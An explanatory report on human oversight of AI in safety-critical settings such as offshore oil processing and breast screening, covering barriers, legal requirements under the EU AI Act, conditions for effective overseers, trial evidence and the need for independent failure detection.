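# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical systems: preventing, controlling and recovering from failures, and learning from incidents

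## What human oversight is for, and the safety concepts behind it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of reducing risk by monitoring an AI system, intervening in it and learning from its failures. Overseers include control-room operators, clinicians, safety drivers in automated cars and remote assistants who help driverless vehicles when they have problems. In industries where a failure can kill, such as oil and gas, nuclear power, transport and medicine, oversight is one safeguard among several. Engineers also test the AI before use, limit what it can do, and install equipment that shuts a process down automatically.

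These industries have supervised ordinary automation for decades. AI is harder to supervise because most current systems get their behaviour from training data, so no engineer has written down what the system should do in every situation, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. Automatic checks can catch only some failures, so in practice a person usually has to watch the system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the checks are limited because, if a conventional program could tell the right answer in every case, the plant would use that program instead of the AI.

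### Who oversees which systems

Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, commissioned the assurance company DNV to study AI in the petroleum industry. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety-related system" for any programmable system that can contribute to a major accident when it fails or gives a wrong result. It sorts these systems into five classes. A safety system detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state, for example through an emergency shutdown. A control and monitoring system runs the process from minute to minute. An advisory system analyses data and suggests what the operator should do next. A planning system schedules work that could cause an accident, such as drilling or heavy lifting. A condition-monitoring system collects equipment data to predict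 breakdowns.

Who oversees the AI depends on the class. A control-room operator watches the control system and may have minutes to act. A maintenance engineer reviewing an AI-written plan may have days, and colleagues to ask, but no alarm will sound if the plan is wrong.

Advisory and planning systems deserve attention because companies are likely to use AI in them first. Strict standards govern safety systems, and Markussen and colleagues think it unlikely that companies will put AI in those soon. Advisory and planning systems have few established standards, so the threshold for using AI is lower, but the harm can still be serious. In one of their examples, a company uses AI analysis to justify testing its equipment less often, so any dangerous fault that develops goes undetected for longer.

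Adelard distinguishes three oversight arrangements by how much the AI does on its own. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all decisions or only the key ones. With a human on the loop, the AI runs by itself and a supervisor steps in when necessary. Adelard considers the human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit systems that make very fast decisions.

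### Barriers, unsafe states and the bowtie

Safety engineers start from hazards, things that could cause harm, such as flammable gas under pressure. They set barriers against each hazard. A barrier is a technical, operational or organisational measure that stops an accident sequence or limits its consequences. Shutdown valves and operators' trained responses to alarms are both barriers. The Norwegian offshore rules are based on the assumption that things will fail however good the design, and on the principle that no single failure or mistake should lead to unacceptable consequences.

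An invented example shows how the pieces fit. On an offshore platform, fluid from the wells flows into a separator, a large steel vessel in which gas rises to the top and leaves for a compressor while liquid settles and drains through a valve at the bottom. An AI controller reads the liquid level and moves the outlet valve to keep the vessel half full. If the level gets too high, liquid enters the gas line and can wreck the compressor, with a gas leak and possibly a fire to follow. (Too low a level is dangerous as well, since gas can then escape through the liquid outlet, but the example follows the high side.)

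An alarm sounds in the control room when the vessel is 70 per cent full. At 80 per cent, an independent high-level trip closes the inlet valve. Liquid would reach the gas line at 90 per cent. The trip has its own level sensor, logic and valve, and shares nothing with the AI controller.

Suppose the wells send a surge of liquid unlike anything in the training data, and the AI controller closes the outlet valve when it should open it. The liquid level rises by two percentage points a minute. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes and the trip acts after 15. Without the trip or an operator, the liquid would reach the gas line after 20 minutes. This is the process safety time, the time from a failure to the harmful event if no person or system intervenes.

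An unsafe state is a condition in which harm will follow unless something intervenes. The separator enters this state as soon as the outlet valve closes, even though the level still reads 50 per cent and no alarm has sounded. A safe state is one in which the process can remain without causing harm. The separator is in a safe state when its inlet is closed and its level is steady.

Shutting a system down does not always put it in a safe state. Some drilling rigs use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position over the well, and Markussen and colleagues cite these as a case where a total shutdown would not be safe. Such a rig needs a backup means of control.

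Engineers often draw all this as a bowtie. Causes, such as poor training data, a faulty sensor, a software error or a cyber-attack, go on the left. Preventive barriers sit between the causes and the unwanted event in the centre, and further barriers sit between that event and its consequences on the right. In the bowtie that Markussen and colleagues draw for AI, the centre is the point at which the AI has delivered data or a command that makes the operation unsafe. In the separator example, this is the closed outlet valve. The surge and the gap in the training data go on the left. The right side has the barriers, first the alarm with the operator's response and then the trip, followed by the consequences, a wrecked compressor and a fire.

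### Five aims, and why two of them are secondary

Overseers can have five aims, and each has its place around the bowtie.

| Aim | Place on the bowtie | On the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention: keeping the AI from bringing about an unsafe state | Left of the centre | Engineers let the AI control the level only at flow rates that its training data cover |
| Control: bringing the process to a safe state after the AI has failed | Right of the centre, close to it | The operator opens the outlet valve by hand, or the trip closes the inlet |
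| Recovery: limiting remaining harm, running without the AI, restoring normal operation | Further right | The crew drain any liquid from the gas line, run the vessel on a conventional controller and later reconnect the AI |
| Investigation: finding out what happened and why | After the event | Engineers use the logs to work out why the AI closed the valve |
| Improvement: changing the system so that the failure is less likely or less harmful | Both sides of the next bowtie | The company adds surges to the training data, or sets the alarm lower |

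The trip acts without the operator, so it is not human oversight, but it determines how much depends on that oversight. If the trip works, the platform only loses some production when an operator misses the alarm, but if the trip has failed, the operator is the last safeguard against the surge damaging the compressor.

Adelard's primary aim for human oversight is "to prevent, control or recover from AI-induced system failures in a ...". Its secondary aim is to support incident investigation and long-term improvement. Adelard does not argue for this order, but the separator example suggests a reason for it. Somebody has 20 minutes to change the outcome, and the crew can still limit the damage after liquid has entered the gas line, whereas an investigation the following week can only affect future events.

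Controlling a failure is different from correcting it, though the difference is easy to overlook in practice. In Adelard's list of error-handling steps, "error control" stops the error from doing more harm, while "error correction" updates the system so that the same error does not return. After the trip has closed the inlet, the separator is safe, but the AI controller still has the fault. If the crew reconnect it unchanged, it will give the same command at the next surge.

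The secondary aims can be just as valuable. If a company runs the same controller on forty separators, one good investigation may do more for safety than one quick operator. For some systems, people can realistically pursue little beyond the secondary aims. Adelard notes that with highly autonomous systems, such as those that make decisions in real time, oversight may be limited to trend analysis, log reviews, periodic checks and audits. Adelard suggests asking whether the benefits justify that much autonomy, and reducing it where they don't.

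### Authors draw the lines in different places

Different sources use different names for the same action. Markussen and colleagues put manual override under "mitigation and recovery" because their bowtie has only two groups of barriers and override comes after the centre. "Control" is more exact, because when the separator operator opens the valve at minute 12, nothing has spilled and there is nothing yet to recover from. The difference is mostly one of labels, but it can mislead. A company could fill the "recovery" part of its safety plan with override buttons and shutdown functions and have no procedure for running the plant without the AI.

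A more substantial disagreement is that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for policy and governance or for review after the fact, and "supervision" for both control and oversight. They draw partly on research about company boards, in which control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. For example, an operator exercises control by adjusting a valve, and a monthly review of alarm logs is oversight.

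Manheim and Homewood care about the distinction between oversight and control because laws and standards require "human oversight" without settling what it is. If after-the-fact review counts, a company could comply by reviewing logs well, even if its operators have no way to stop the AI. That seems a real risk. But the boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest, as Manheim and Homewood largely concede. They class anomaly detection, where a person gets an alert and then intervenes, as preventive oversight that depends on control to work. They also describe a factory line with human quality inspectors, which management can treat either as an automated line with oversight added or as a single system with a human in the loop. The same difficulty arises with the separator alarm and the operator who answers it.

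Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, prefer the term "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents", within the limits of what humans can do. It covers design, operation and learning from accidents. They put design first because they follow the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking of safety measures with removing a hazard at the top and procedures, training and protective equipment near the bottom. Relying on an operator to stay alert for a rare failure is a weak measure on that ranking.

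Johnsen and Park consider their term more useful than the "human oversight" of European law because theirs requires organisations to design systems that keep people in control. Their literature review, interviews, workshops and accident case studies make a persuasive case that design is important. But they overstate the contrast with European law, which also places a design duty on manufacturers (see the next part).

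A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, produced a broader definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

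They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who notices that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it does systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order a retraining does compliance oversight. These layers fit the five aims fairly well, since the radiologist serves the primary aims and the developer mainly the secondary ones. There's no reason to expect the same person to be good at both jobs.

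### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act uses "oversight" in a sense that Manheim and Homewood would mostly call control. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended in July 2026, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put such a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

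The provider must also put overseers in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
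- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

The last item suits the separator, where stopping the flow is safe, but is harder to apply to the rig on thrusters. On a generous reading, the AI halts while another controller holds the rig in place, but a provider who fitted only a stop button would leave the crew worse off than before. Article 14 also covers only the period of use. It does not cover investigation or improvement, and the Act deals with the reporting of serious incidents in a separate chapter.

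None of this binds companies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Offshore operators still have reason to prepare, because Markussen and colleagues expect the Act to reach companies whose infrastructure is critical for the EU's gas supply.

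The European technical standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is also unfinished. The German standards institute published its edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, with public comments open until 7 October 2026. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector. DIN's table of contents has headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also lists "safe state transition" among the intervention functions, which is a better term for the rig than "stop button".

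The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, also appears only as a draft in the German and British national catalogues. DIN's entry, *Information technology* (2025), gives a comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. BSI's entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), has the letters DC in its number, which mark it as a draft for comment, even though it is labelled "Current" and gives a publication date of 24 November 2025.

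### What an overseer needs

Law and standards mostly describe what the system must offer, whereas *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts with the person overseeing it. The paper takes risk reduction as the main objective and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This may require a stop button on a factory robot, while for an AI tool that scores university applications it may be enough that someone can disregard the score. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The separator's override could easily be a pseudo-option if it runs on the same computer as the AI controller, because a fault in that computer can disable both. Markussen and colleagues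 say that such an override is not an independent barrier.

The second condition is epistemic access, which means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation. The separator operator has to realise that the level is rising for the wrong reason, and know which valve to move and what effect that will have. Noticing the failure is often the hardest part, particularly when the only evidence comes from the AI system itself.

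Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or the job itself can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. This places the fault more in the design of the work than in the worker.

The fourth condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. An operator whose bonus depends on production has a motive to delay shutting off the wells. Similarly, people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand to avoid the paperwork.

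Article 14 covers these conditions unevenly. The five abilities it lists deal at length with knowledge and the power to intervene, but they address attention mainly through automation bias and hardly address motivation. This is partly unavoidable, since a manufacturer has little influence over the bonuses another organisation pays its staff. A system can therefore have every feature on the list and still have an ineffective overseer.

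Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, an operator whose override cannot work is not responsible for preventing the harm, even if her company has named her as the person responsible for the AI controller.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because it varies with the setting. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. That test works where errors are frequent, as in reading scans, but it works badly for the separator. Ten years without an overfill may show that the operators are good, or only that no surge ever caused the controller to make an error.

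## Preventing an unsafe state: limits on use, approval of outputs and early warning

Prevention, on the left of the bowtie, begins before the AI goes into use, when somebody has to decide where it may operate and how much it may do by itself. Once it is running, overseers can approve or reject its outputs, look for signs that it is becoming less reliable, and withdraw it when conditions fall outside the agreed limits.

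### Setting limits before use

Engineers and managers usually set the limits using a hazard analysis, test results and a description of the training data. These limits include how much the AI may do without human approval. Adelard proposes four levels of autonomy, shown here with invented examples from the separator.

| Level | What the AI does | On the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information but no suggested action | Summarises the last hour's inflow and liquid level |
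| Advice | Suggests an action, which a person must actively accept | Recommends a position for the outlet valve |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, while an operator can intervene or veto | Moves the outlet valve within a fixed range |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex sequences of actions across several systems | Runs the wells, separator and compressor together |

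Adelard recommends learning how to justify the first three levels before attempting full autonomy. When an AI controls a single valve, engineers can list the ways its output can be wrong, such as too high or too low, but they can't list every sequence of actions that a fully autonomous system might plan. A monitor for a fully autonomous system can therefore only react once the plant is in an unsafe state.

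Autonomy is also one of the three main factors that Adelard says determine how much human oversight a system needs and what form it can take. The second is the criticality of the function, meaning how much risk a failure brings and how well the rest of the system tolerates it. The third is the interface, which determines whether an operator can question the AI or must infer its condition from indirect cues. These factors can conflict, since more autonomy makes oversight both more necessary and more difficult. Reducing the autonomy is one way to resolve this conflict, but Adelard expects that some highly critical functions will have to do without AI.

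Engineers can also limit the AI's outputs. For example, a mechanical stop could keep the separator's liquid outlet valve at least 30 per cent open. During a surge, some liquid would then keep draining whatever the AI commanded, even if nobody noticed a fault. At a low inflow, however, the stop could cause the vessel to empty and let gas out through the liquid outlet. The company therefore has to show that every permitted valve position is safe at every permitted inflow. Even that would not justify using the AI, because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe.

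Limits on operating conditions are harder to define. Adelard describes an operational envelope that should lie inside both a safe region, where the plant stays safe, and an effective region, where testing supports the AI's performance. Some conditions are difficult to measure, such as whether a photograph is bright enough for an image-recognition system. The AI can also perform badly in parts of the permitted range. If the limits allow inflows of 80 to 120 cubic metres an hour but nearly all the training data lie between 95 and 105, the AI may be weak near both ends. Adelard therefore wants the description of the operating environment to include how often different inputs occur, as well as their outer limits.

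Operating restrictions can also give people more time if prevention fails. Markussen and colleagues warn that operators struggle to see small deviations, which is a particular problem when a plant runs close to its safety limits. Normally running the separator 50 per cent full instead of 65 would give operators 20 minutes instead of 12.5 to respond to a closed outlet valve.

### Approving or rejecting each output

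An overseer who approves outputs receives a proposed action, ideally with the data behind it, and decides whether it goes ahead. This can stop a bad maintenance plan or an unsafe valve setting before it has any effect. Approval mostly suits advice and planning, where there is time to review the output.

Companies often call this arrangement a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different roles. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three of them using the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause and question an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as "real" only if the person's answers can lead to different results, and the power to halt the program is not enough.

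In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions and can change what the program does only by stopping it. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner that offers a driver one route to take or ignore. In an "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the result, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In "involved interaction", the exchange has no fixed length. The driver says she wants to visit a sibling and answers questions about dates and luggage, and the planner may end up suggesting the train.

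These roles correspond to standard concepts in mathematics. With trivial monitoring, the program computes a function that does not depend on the person. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program consults its oracle (the person) once and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult the oracle repeatedly and compute in between. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) options, but no person could make that choice.

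Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person has more chances to notice and correct a problem. But roles can become unclear, people get tired, and legal responsibility becomes harder to assign. A long exchange may also look like careful scrutiny when the person's contributions hardly change the result. The power to stop the system may be more useful than the name "trivial monitoring" suggests, since a person can often see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. However, rejecting an output only prevents harm if the process is safe without it. Rejecting a new maintenance plan leaves the old one in place, whereas a rig that uses thrusters to hold its position cannot go long without a command.

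An endpoint action makes the outcome depend heavily on one judgement. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground, AI scanners flagged people who might be carrying weapons, and staff then searched them. In April 2025, two men allegedly got firearms through. Human error was the early explanation, but Chiodo and colleagues suggest that large crowds and frequent false alarms may have worn staff down. They give no false-alarm rate.

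A person who has to confirm an output can also fail because they have incomplete information. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, a detection system that did not use AI sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. A guard went to check the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

### Why advice can still cause an accident

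Limiting an AI to advice prevents it from acting directly. If an advisory system recommended closing the separator's outlet valve during a surge, the valve would not move until the operator agreed, and an operator who could see the level rising would probably refuse. An unstable output also could not move the valve back and forth by itself.

The remaining danger is that a person carries out the bad advice. Operators can often check information against another source, but Adelard considers advice much harder to verify because operators also have to understand the reasons for it. Omissions are a further problem because, if the AI fails to mention a surge, the operator has no recommendation to reject.

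Adelard lists several reasons why people rely too much on such systems. They may assume that the AI works equally well on all inputs or has considered everything they can see themselves. They may doubt their own ability at a complex task, or trust a system because it used to be reliable. People can also rely too little on a system, as when repeated false alarms lead operators to ignore a genuine one. All this can get worse if a company buys the AI to handle more work with less experienced staff, because the people checking the advice may have neither the time nor the knowledge to find its mistakes.

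In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. For the separator, this would mean keeping the independent high-level trip even if the AI only gives advice.

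### Does adding a person improve results?

EDPS also calls it misleading to assume that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone, and experiments support that warning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

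The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When classifying bird pictures, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

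Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the findings agree with the earlier, conventional analysis, so such errors are unlikely to explain them entirely.

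The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. That comparison was exploratory and cannot show that the division caused the better results.

These studies mostly compare average performance, whereas a safety overseer is there to prevent harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong and dangerous. An overseer rejects 30 of the dangerous ones but also 40 good ones. Errors rise from 50 to 60, so accuracy falls from 95 to 94 per cent, yet only 20 dangerous recommendations get through. If a mistaken rejection causes only a short delay, this overseer is well worth having. If rejecting a good recommendation is itself dangerous, the case for having one is much weaker. A company therefore needs to count the two kinds of error separately before it decides that approval makes a system safer.

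### Using risk scores to divide human attention

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on how to divide work between people and AI. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer and radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether programmes could use an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

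*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more, but radiologists first read these examinations without the marks.

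As well as allocating work, the AI influenced which women were recalled for further tests. Radiologists saw its risk score and were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false positive. For this small group, the AI in effect set the default decision. As safeguards, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and examinations that the software failed to process went to standard reading.

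*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and the false-positive rate was not significantly higher. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard-reading group.

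A screening method can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 per cent fewer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

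MASAI is strong evidence that this arrangement can save work without making screening worse. The trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because no group was screened by AI alone. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites a German study of 463,094 women that also found more cancers with AI (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000), which suggests that the benefit is not limited to Malmö.

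In this arrangement, a cancer with a low score gets less human attention. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which examinations with the top score included 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 45 per cent of interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result and a high AI score sends the examination to a joint review even if neither radiologist selected it. This keeps the human judgements independent but does not reduce the number of first or second readings.

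Other industries cannot simply copy the method. Screening programmes find hundreds of cancers and can eventually check the risk scores against them. The separator's operators might see only one dangerous surge in ten years, so they would have little evidence that it was safe to stop watching when the risk score was low.

### Watching for early signs of trouble

An AI can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. One common cause is what Adelard calls data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, perhaps because the plant runs differently or a sensor degrades. An engineer can watch for drift using sensor checks, statistics on recent inputs and comparisons of past outputs with what happened. The engineer can then repair a sensor, narrow the operating limits or have the model retrained before a wrong output causes harm.

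Suppose the separator's level sensor reads one percentage point lower each month. Each reading looks normal, and the AI keeps the displayed level at 50 per cent. After ten months the true level is 60 per cent, and a closed outlet valve would send liquid into the gas line after 15 minutes instead of 20. Regular comparison with a second sensor would reveal the drift long before that. Checking only the AI's performance would not, because the drifting sensor would still show the level at 50 per cent.

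Comparing outputs with outcomes can also take too long. In MASAI, the interval cancers took up to two years to appear. Checking inputs gives earlier warning, but it cannot show that the AI is handling them correctly.

Many AI systems also produce a confidence value. EDPS recommends these values to help operators assess how reliable an output is, but Adelard warns that they are at best approximations and that nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them to calculate reliability. Outputs marked "95 per cent confident" are not necessarily right 95 times in 100, because the figure may only reflect the strength of the model's output signal or how stable the answer is when the input changes slightly. Since the value usually comes from the AI or depends on its outputs, it can be wrong for the same reason as the answer. Adelard is equally cautious about automatic detectors of unfamiliar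 inputs, because they too depend on the training data.

The two positions are compatible if overseers check low-confidence outputs more closely but still check high-confidence ones. A company that wants to rely on high scores needs evidence like that from breast screening, where researchers have compared the scores with known cancers.

That evidence may no longer apply after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older, with almost no difference for interval cancers. This is an improvement, but the same score now has a different meaning. MASAI's researchers chose the cut-off for the highest-risk 1 per cent from scores observed in their own screening population,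 so a clinic that changed versions would have to recheck it. Adelard recommends extensive retesting after any change to the data, model or training process, because new errors can appear in places that seem unrelated to the change.

### Withdrawing the AI when conditions leave the limits

Withdrawal is preventive when it happens before the AI gives a harmful output. When the overseer learns that conditions are approaching or crossing a limit, they decide whether to restrict or disconnect the AI. This can stop the AI from operating on inputs for which nobody has shown it to be safe.

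Overseers should not expect an AI system to alert them when it needs intervention. EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, unless its designers have built in a way to hand over control. The system may also fail to detect the problem. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so the truck could not trigger a handover.

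Simple limits that another instrument can measure are therefore more dependable, even if they exclude some conditions that the AI could handle. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower operating range when the full one is too complex to monitor. Engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the AI, for example by installing lights and monitoring their brightness. They can also use location tracking to keep a vehicle inside an approved area.

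The threshold has to leave the crew time to act. Suppose the separator's AI has adequate training data for inflows up to 120 cubic metres an hour, and the crew need five minutes to put a conventional controller in charge. If the inflow can rise by two cubic metres an hour every minute, they must start the switch when it reaches 110. When a well restart is planned, they can switch before the flow changes. If an unexpected surge takes the inflow from 100 to 150 within a minute, they cannot switch in time, and safety then depends on the barriers on the right of the bowtie.

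For slower processes, the limit can be a measured result. Before the MASAI trial's safety analysis of 80,000 women, its researchers decided that the detection rate in the AI group had to be more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. Setting the limit in advance would have made a bad result harder to explain away, but this limit was loose. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000, so AI-supported screening could have found about 40 per cent fewer than that and still have passed. A hospital using such a system routinely would need a tighter limit and more frequent checks.

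Withdrawing the AI also requires a replacement. The separator has a conventional controller, but Adelard thinks many AI systems will have no such backup. A person then has to take over, so the operating plan has to include someone who has the time and skill to do the work. Without that person, a supervisor who sees conditions moving outside the limits has a strong incentive to keep the AI running.

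## Noticing that the AI has failed

When prevention fails, somebody has to notice the failure before anyone can respond. On the separator, liquid reaches the gas line 20 minutes after the AI closes the outlet valve, so the longer the operator takes to notice, the less time is left to act. Markussen and colleagues expect detection to be the main difficulty in using AI safely in many cases, especially where companies rely on people to do it.

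### From error to recognition

An overseer discovers an AI error only if the error has an effect that an instrument can measure or a person can see. A signal of that effect, such as an alarm or a changing number on a screen, must then reach the overseer, who must notice it and recognise what it means.

The closed valve stops the outflow from the separator, and the liquid level starts to rise. A flow meter and a level sensor send their readings to the control room. The operator, who may be busy with another part of the plant, has to look at the right screen and realise that the level is rising because the outlet is shut rather than because more liquid is coming in.

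Suppose each of these four steps works nine times in ten, provided the ones before it have worked. The operator then discovers about 66 per cent of errors (0.9<sup>4</sup>). Training operators to recognise every sign they notice would raise the figure only to 73 per cent (0.9<sup>3</sup>), because it would not fix missing sensors or unread screens. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and the overseer's ability to identify them.

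The choice of signal also affects how much time the operator has to respond. The level alarm sounds 10 minutes after the valve closes, whereas the outlet flow meter drops to zero within seconds. An alarm on low outflow would therefore give the operator nearly 10 more minutes. However, it would also sound whenever the AI closed the valve for a good reason, such as refilling a vessel that had run low.

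### Why an AI in an unfamiliar situation may raise no alarm

Conventional control systems raise alarms for conditions that their designers anticipated, such as a broken cable or a reading outside its normal range. An AI model can produce a wrong output when no such condition is present. It produces an output for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A command to close the outlet valve, for example, can be the wrong action even if the command is valid and the computer that sends it is working perfectly.

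Image classifiers show the same problem. Suppose an engineer trains one to label photographs of pipes as sound, corroded or cracked, with scores that always add up to 100 per cent. If someone gives it a photograph of a seagull, it will still produce one of the three labels, possibly with a high score. It cannot reject the picture unless its designers have added a separate check.

According to Markussen and colleagues, an AI system may fail without raising an alarm when it meets a rare situation that its training did not cover, or when there is a mistake in the software that contains the AI. Any barrier that a person has to activate will then work only if someone can tell from other information that something is wrong. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the AI system is working.

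The AI system's own warnings are still useful. Markussen and colleagues want a system to warn operators when it detects that its information may be wrong, but they regard this as only a first line of defence.

### Why detection has to be independent

Markussen and colleagues argue that a barrier must work regardless of what caused the unsafe state. The cause may lie anywhere in the software that contains the AI, including the parts that produce its alarms and screens, so only a detector completely independent of that software can be relied on whatever the cause.

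Suppose the signal from the separator's level sensor passes through the AI controller, which filters out the effects of foam and waves before sending the level to the operator's screen. During an unfamiliar surge, the controller closes the outlet valve, and its filter treats the rising signal as foam. After 10 minutes the true level is 70 per cent, but the screen still shows 50. If the high-level alarm uses the same filtered value, it doesn't sound. The operator then learns of the failure only when the independent trip closes the inlet after 15 minutes or, if the trip has failed, when liquid reaches the compressor.

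A separate level sensor, with its own wiring and display, would show 60 per cent after 5 minutes and could sound the alarm after 10 minutes. A second screen connected to the AI controller, or a chatbot that answered questions about the plant from the controller's data, would only repeat the false reading.

It can be hard to tell from the control room whether two instruments are independent, because they may send their readings through the same software. Markussen and colleagues warn that one software fault or one set of poor data can mislead both the AI and the operator. Engineers therefore have to trace each reading back to its instrument.

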